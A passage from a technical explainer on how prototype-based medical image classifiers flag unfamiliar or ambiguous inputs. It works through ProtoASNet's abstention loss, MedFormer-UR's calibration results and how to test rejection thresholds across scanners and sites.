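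3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

In the 10,000-input example, suppose q is 20%. To flag 50 inputs, the procedure needs 50 p-values of 0.001 or less. About 10 familiar inputs will have p-values that low by chance, so about 40 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs must lie farther out than 99.9% of familiar ones. If the detector can't separate them this well, the procedure flags few inputs or none, and the unfamiliar ones pass. FPR95 doesn't measure this ability because it describes a much looser threshold. With only 1,000 held-out examples, the smallest possible p-value is just under 0.001, so the procedure can't flag fewer than 50 inputs at a time.

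### How medical studies handle unknown inputs

A similarity threshold is well suited to medical imaging, because wrong answers can be very harmful and a specialist is often available to take over. A rare disease, an imaging artifact or a different scanner can easily produce an image that matches no prototype, but few medical prototype models can reject such an image.

In 98 of the 101 core studies that Le and colleagues examined, each prototype is a single point with no spread, so an image's distance from a prototype doesn't show how unusual the image is for its class. Setting a separate threshold for each class would supply some of the missing information. The other three studies use probability distributions, such as the Gaussian prototypes discussed earlier, but Le and colleagues warn that using distributions doesn't by itself guarantee calibrated uncertainty.

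Only four of the 101 studies explicitly detect or reject unknown inputs. Two of them give each known class several prototypes, and one of these two also generates artificial unknown examples and pushes them away from the prototypes during training. The third detects unfamiliar tissue slides, and the fourth, ProtoASNet, classifies heart ultrasound videos. Of the 26 core studies that explain predictions with image parts or example cases, only four report results on data from a source they didn't use in training.

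These counts don't describe all medical practice. For classification and segmentation, the two largest areas, Le and colleagues kept only 49 of 434 studies, mainly those that changed the prototype design and tested the change. A hospital may have added a similarity threshold to an existing design and not been counted.

Instead of setting a threshold, a developer could show clinicians the closest prototypes and let them judge the match. The survey found only one reader study with clinicians, in which Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Seeing a prototype model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the model's explanations made them more confident but didn't significantly reduce the error further, and some clinicians did worse. The study wasn't about unfamiliar images, but it gives little reason to expect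 that showing people the prototypes will make them notice a poor match.

### Prototypes that absorb the anomaly

To accommodate new scanners and patients, some anomaly detectors build their prototypes of normal tissue from the test image itself. They reconstruct the image from those prototypes and mark poorly reconstructed areas as abnormal. This adjusts for an unusually bright scan, for instance, but the prototypes may also include features of diseased tissue.

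Suppose one feature is 0 in healthy patches and 10 in a tumor, and the single prototype is the average over the image. If the tumor fills 5% of the image, the prototype is at 0.5 and the tumor is 9.5 units away from it. If the tumor fills 40%, the prototype is at 4, so the tumor is 6 units away and healthy tissue is 4 units away. With two prototypes, one could match the tumor exactly, and the tumor's distance to its nearest prototype would be zero. A stored prototype of healthy tissue would stay at 0, so the tumor would always be 10 units away from it.

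High similarity to a prototype from the same image is therefore poor evidence that tissue is normal, and the largest abnormalities may be the easiest to miss. Le and colleagues mention this risk but don't report how often it occurs.

### ProtoASNet and unclear heart videos

In aortic stenosis, one of the heart's valves stiffens and no longer opens fully. Doctors usually grade the disease with Doppler ultrasound, which measures blood flow and requires special training. In *ProtoASNet*, Vaseli, Gu and colleagues (2023) trained a prototype classifier to grade it as absent, early or significant from ordinary ultrasound videos. They wanted the classifier to alert the user when more than one grade was plausible because the valve was hard to see, as it sometimes is.

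ProtoASNet has ten prototypes for each grade and ten more for uncertainty. The last layer combines an input's similarities to the prototypes into a score for each grade and one for uncertainty. A softmax then turns the uncertainty score into a number α between 0 and 1.

Nobody had labeled which training videos were unclear, so the model has to learn this from its own difficulties. If it gives the correct grade a probability p, the abstention loss is

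−log((1 − α)p + α) − 0.3 · log(1 − α).

The first term is calculated as if a fraction α of the correct answer had been mixed into the prediction, and the second penalizes a larger α. When the correct grade has probability p = 0.5, the loss is 0.69 at α = 0 and falls to its minimum of 0.49 at α = 0.54. With p = 0.9, any α above zero increases the loss. Raising α from zero reduces the loss only when p is below 1/1.3, or about 0.77. Training therefore raises α on videos where p is below this threshold, and the uncertainty prototypes move towards features that these videos share. At regular intervals, training replaces each uncertainty prototype with the closest features from a real training video of any grade.

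The warning therefore comes from high similarity to stored unclear videos, not from low similarity to every stored video. Vaseli and colleagues accordingly describe α as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. A video of a different organ may not resemble the unclear heart videos any more than the clear ones.

The softmax also discards the overall level of similarity, as in the earliest examples. The last layer initially computes each score as the sum of ten similarities between 0 and 1, and a training term encourages it to keep that form. In that form, if an input has a similarity of 0.6 to every uncertainty prototype and 0.3 to all the others, the scores are 6 and 3, and α is 0.87. Similarities of 0.3 and 0 give the same α, even though the input is much less like anything in the training data. If all forty similarities are equal, α is 0.25, whether they are high or low.

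The main dataset contained 2,572 examinations from one hospital, including 258 for testing. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the three grades. XProtoNet, adapted here to video, is a similar prototype model without uncertainty prototypes.

| Model | Single videos | Whole examinations |
|---|---|---|
| XProtoNet | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Earlier video model without prototypes | 76.0% | 78.3% |
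| ProtoASNet | 75.4% | 80.0% |

For a whole examination, ProtoASNet averages the probabilities from all its videos. A video with an α of 0.8 has only 0.2 left to divide among the three grades, so it has little influence. This reduced influence is a mild form of abstention, and Vaseli and colleagues think it may have contributed to the result on whole examinations. But ProtoASNet's lead of 1.7 points over the model without prototypes is only about as large as the variation between runs. On still images, the version with uncertainty prototypes performed about the same as XProtoNet (73.9% against 73.8%).

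They also tested whether α could identify wrong answers, and it seemed to do so better than the entropy of the class probabilities in a version without uncertainty prototypes. They compared the two by AUROC, but a hospital would also need to know how much accuracy it would gain by withholding predictions for, say, a tenth of its examinations. Removing the training terms that gather each class and separate it from the others improved error detection but reduced accuracy. Sharma and colleagues saw a similar improvement in rejecting unknown network traffic when they removed such terms.

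The choice of data makes it hard to tell how α would respond to unfamiliar videos. Vaseli and colleagues kept only examinations whose Doppler measurements agreed, which makes the labels more reliable but probably excludes many borderline patients. A specialist also removed videos that software had assigned to the wrong view of the heart. Such videos would be a common kind of unfamiliar input in a clinic. Le and colleagues include ProtoASNet among the four studies that deal with unknown inputs, but the evidence for it concerns ambiguity.

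Saadat and colleagues (2025) called ProtoASNet the state of the art for grading aortic stenosis from ordinary ultrasound videos, and used it to extract features for their own system, PRECISE-AS. *Reliable Multi-View Learning with Conformal Prediction for Aortic Stenosis Classification in Echocardiography* (2024) handles unclear images differently, by predicting a set of possible grades that grows as uncertainty rises. A set that contains the true grade can be more useful to a doctor than a refusal, but no set of grades is right for an image of something other than the heart.

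### MedFormer-UR and weak matches

*MedFormer-UR* (Sibhai, Alkhateeb and Ahmed, 2026) comes closer to the original argument, stating that comparison with prototypes makes confident predictions less likely when no strong match exists. Its model adds prototypes and an uncertainty estimate to MedFormer, an existing medical image classifier.

The model's formula only partly supports this, because weak matches lower confidence only if they are about equally weak for every class. For each class, the model exponentiates the similarities between image patches and the class's prototypes and adds up the results. The class's probability is its share of the total over all classes. Suppose an image has one patch, each of two classes has one prototype, and the model multiplies cosine similarities by 10. Cosines of 0.9 and 0.5 give the first class a probability of 0.98, and so do cosines of 0.3 and −0.1.

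The separate uncertainty estimate could in principle fill this gap, but nothing in the training objective requires it to be high for unfamiliar images. A small network, rather than distance to the prototypes, determines how much evidence each patch has for each class. The uncertainty is C/(C + total evidence), where C is the number of classes. With two classes, it is 1 if there is no evidence and 0.1 if the total is 18.

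The model uses this uncertainty to limit how much it refines its features, and a setting called β controls the strength of one such limit. Sibhai and colleagues tried 15 values of β when classifying mammogram findings as benign or malignant. They measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. The other columns show accuracy when the model answers only the cases it is most certain about.

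| Model | Calibration error | Accuracy, 50% answered | Accuracy, 70% answered | Accuracy, 90% answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFormer | 0.184 | 79.3% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| MedFormer-UR, β = 0 | 0.117 | 80.1% | 74.4% | 70.3% |
| MedFormer-UR, β = 0.8 | 0.069 | 79.8% | 75.1% | 69.1% |
| MedFormer-UR, β = 0.9 | 0.228 | 68.5% | 66.1% | 63.6% |

The best setting reduced the calibration error by more than half, but a slightly higher β raised it above the original model's. Four of the 15 settings were worse than the original. Because these figures come from the test images, a developer who had to choose β in advance should expect a smaller improvement than the best setting achieved. The published values for β = 0.3 and β = 0.85 are identical on all four calibration measures, which suggests a copying error.

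Withholding answers raised accuracy, but even when the model answered only half of the cases, about one answer in five was wrong. The original MedFormer did almost as well. The cases were ranked by the model's uncertainty, not by similarity, and all the mammograms came from the same collection as the training data, so the results don't test low similarity as a warning. The evidence on similarity is a few example mammograms, in which ambiguous cases had weaker or competing matches. Sibhai and colleagues leave tests on images from other sources to future work.

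### Testing a threshold before a hospital relies on it

Le and colleagues call on researchers to plot risk-coverage curves and measure calibration error under controlled changes of scanner, site and disease, and to check whether a model's explanations stay stable under these changes.

A controlled test changes one thing at a time. Scanning the same patients on two machines would separate the effect of the scanner from differences between patients. Data from a second hospital with the same type of scanner would show the effect of the site. To simulate a new disease, researchers could leave one disease out of training and add its images to the test set at several realistic rates, because the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the disease is.

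The threshold should stay at the value chosen at the original hospital. Suppose the share of familiar scans that pass falls from 95% to 74% on a new scanner, as in the Gaussian example. If the classifier is wrong on 30% of the withheld scans and 5% of the others, the threshold is catching less reliable predictions. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of both groups, the extra refusals create work without reducing the error rate.

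A hospital could reset the threshold using scans from the new scanner, which would bring the false-alarm rate back to about 5%. But this wouldn't make the classifier more accurate on those scans. If the extra refusals were justified, resetting the threshold would let the wrong answers through, so the hospital should first check a labeled sample from the new scanner.
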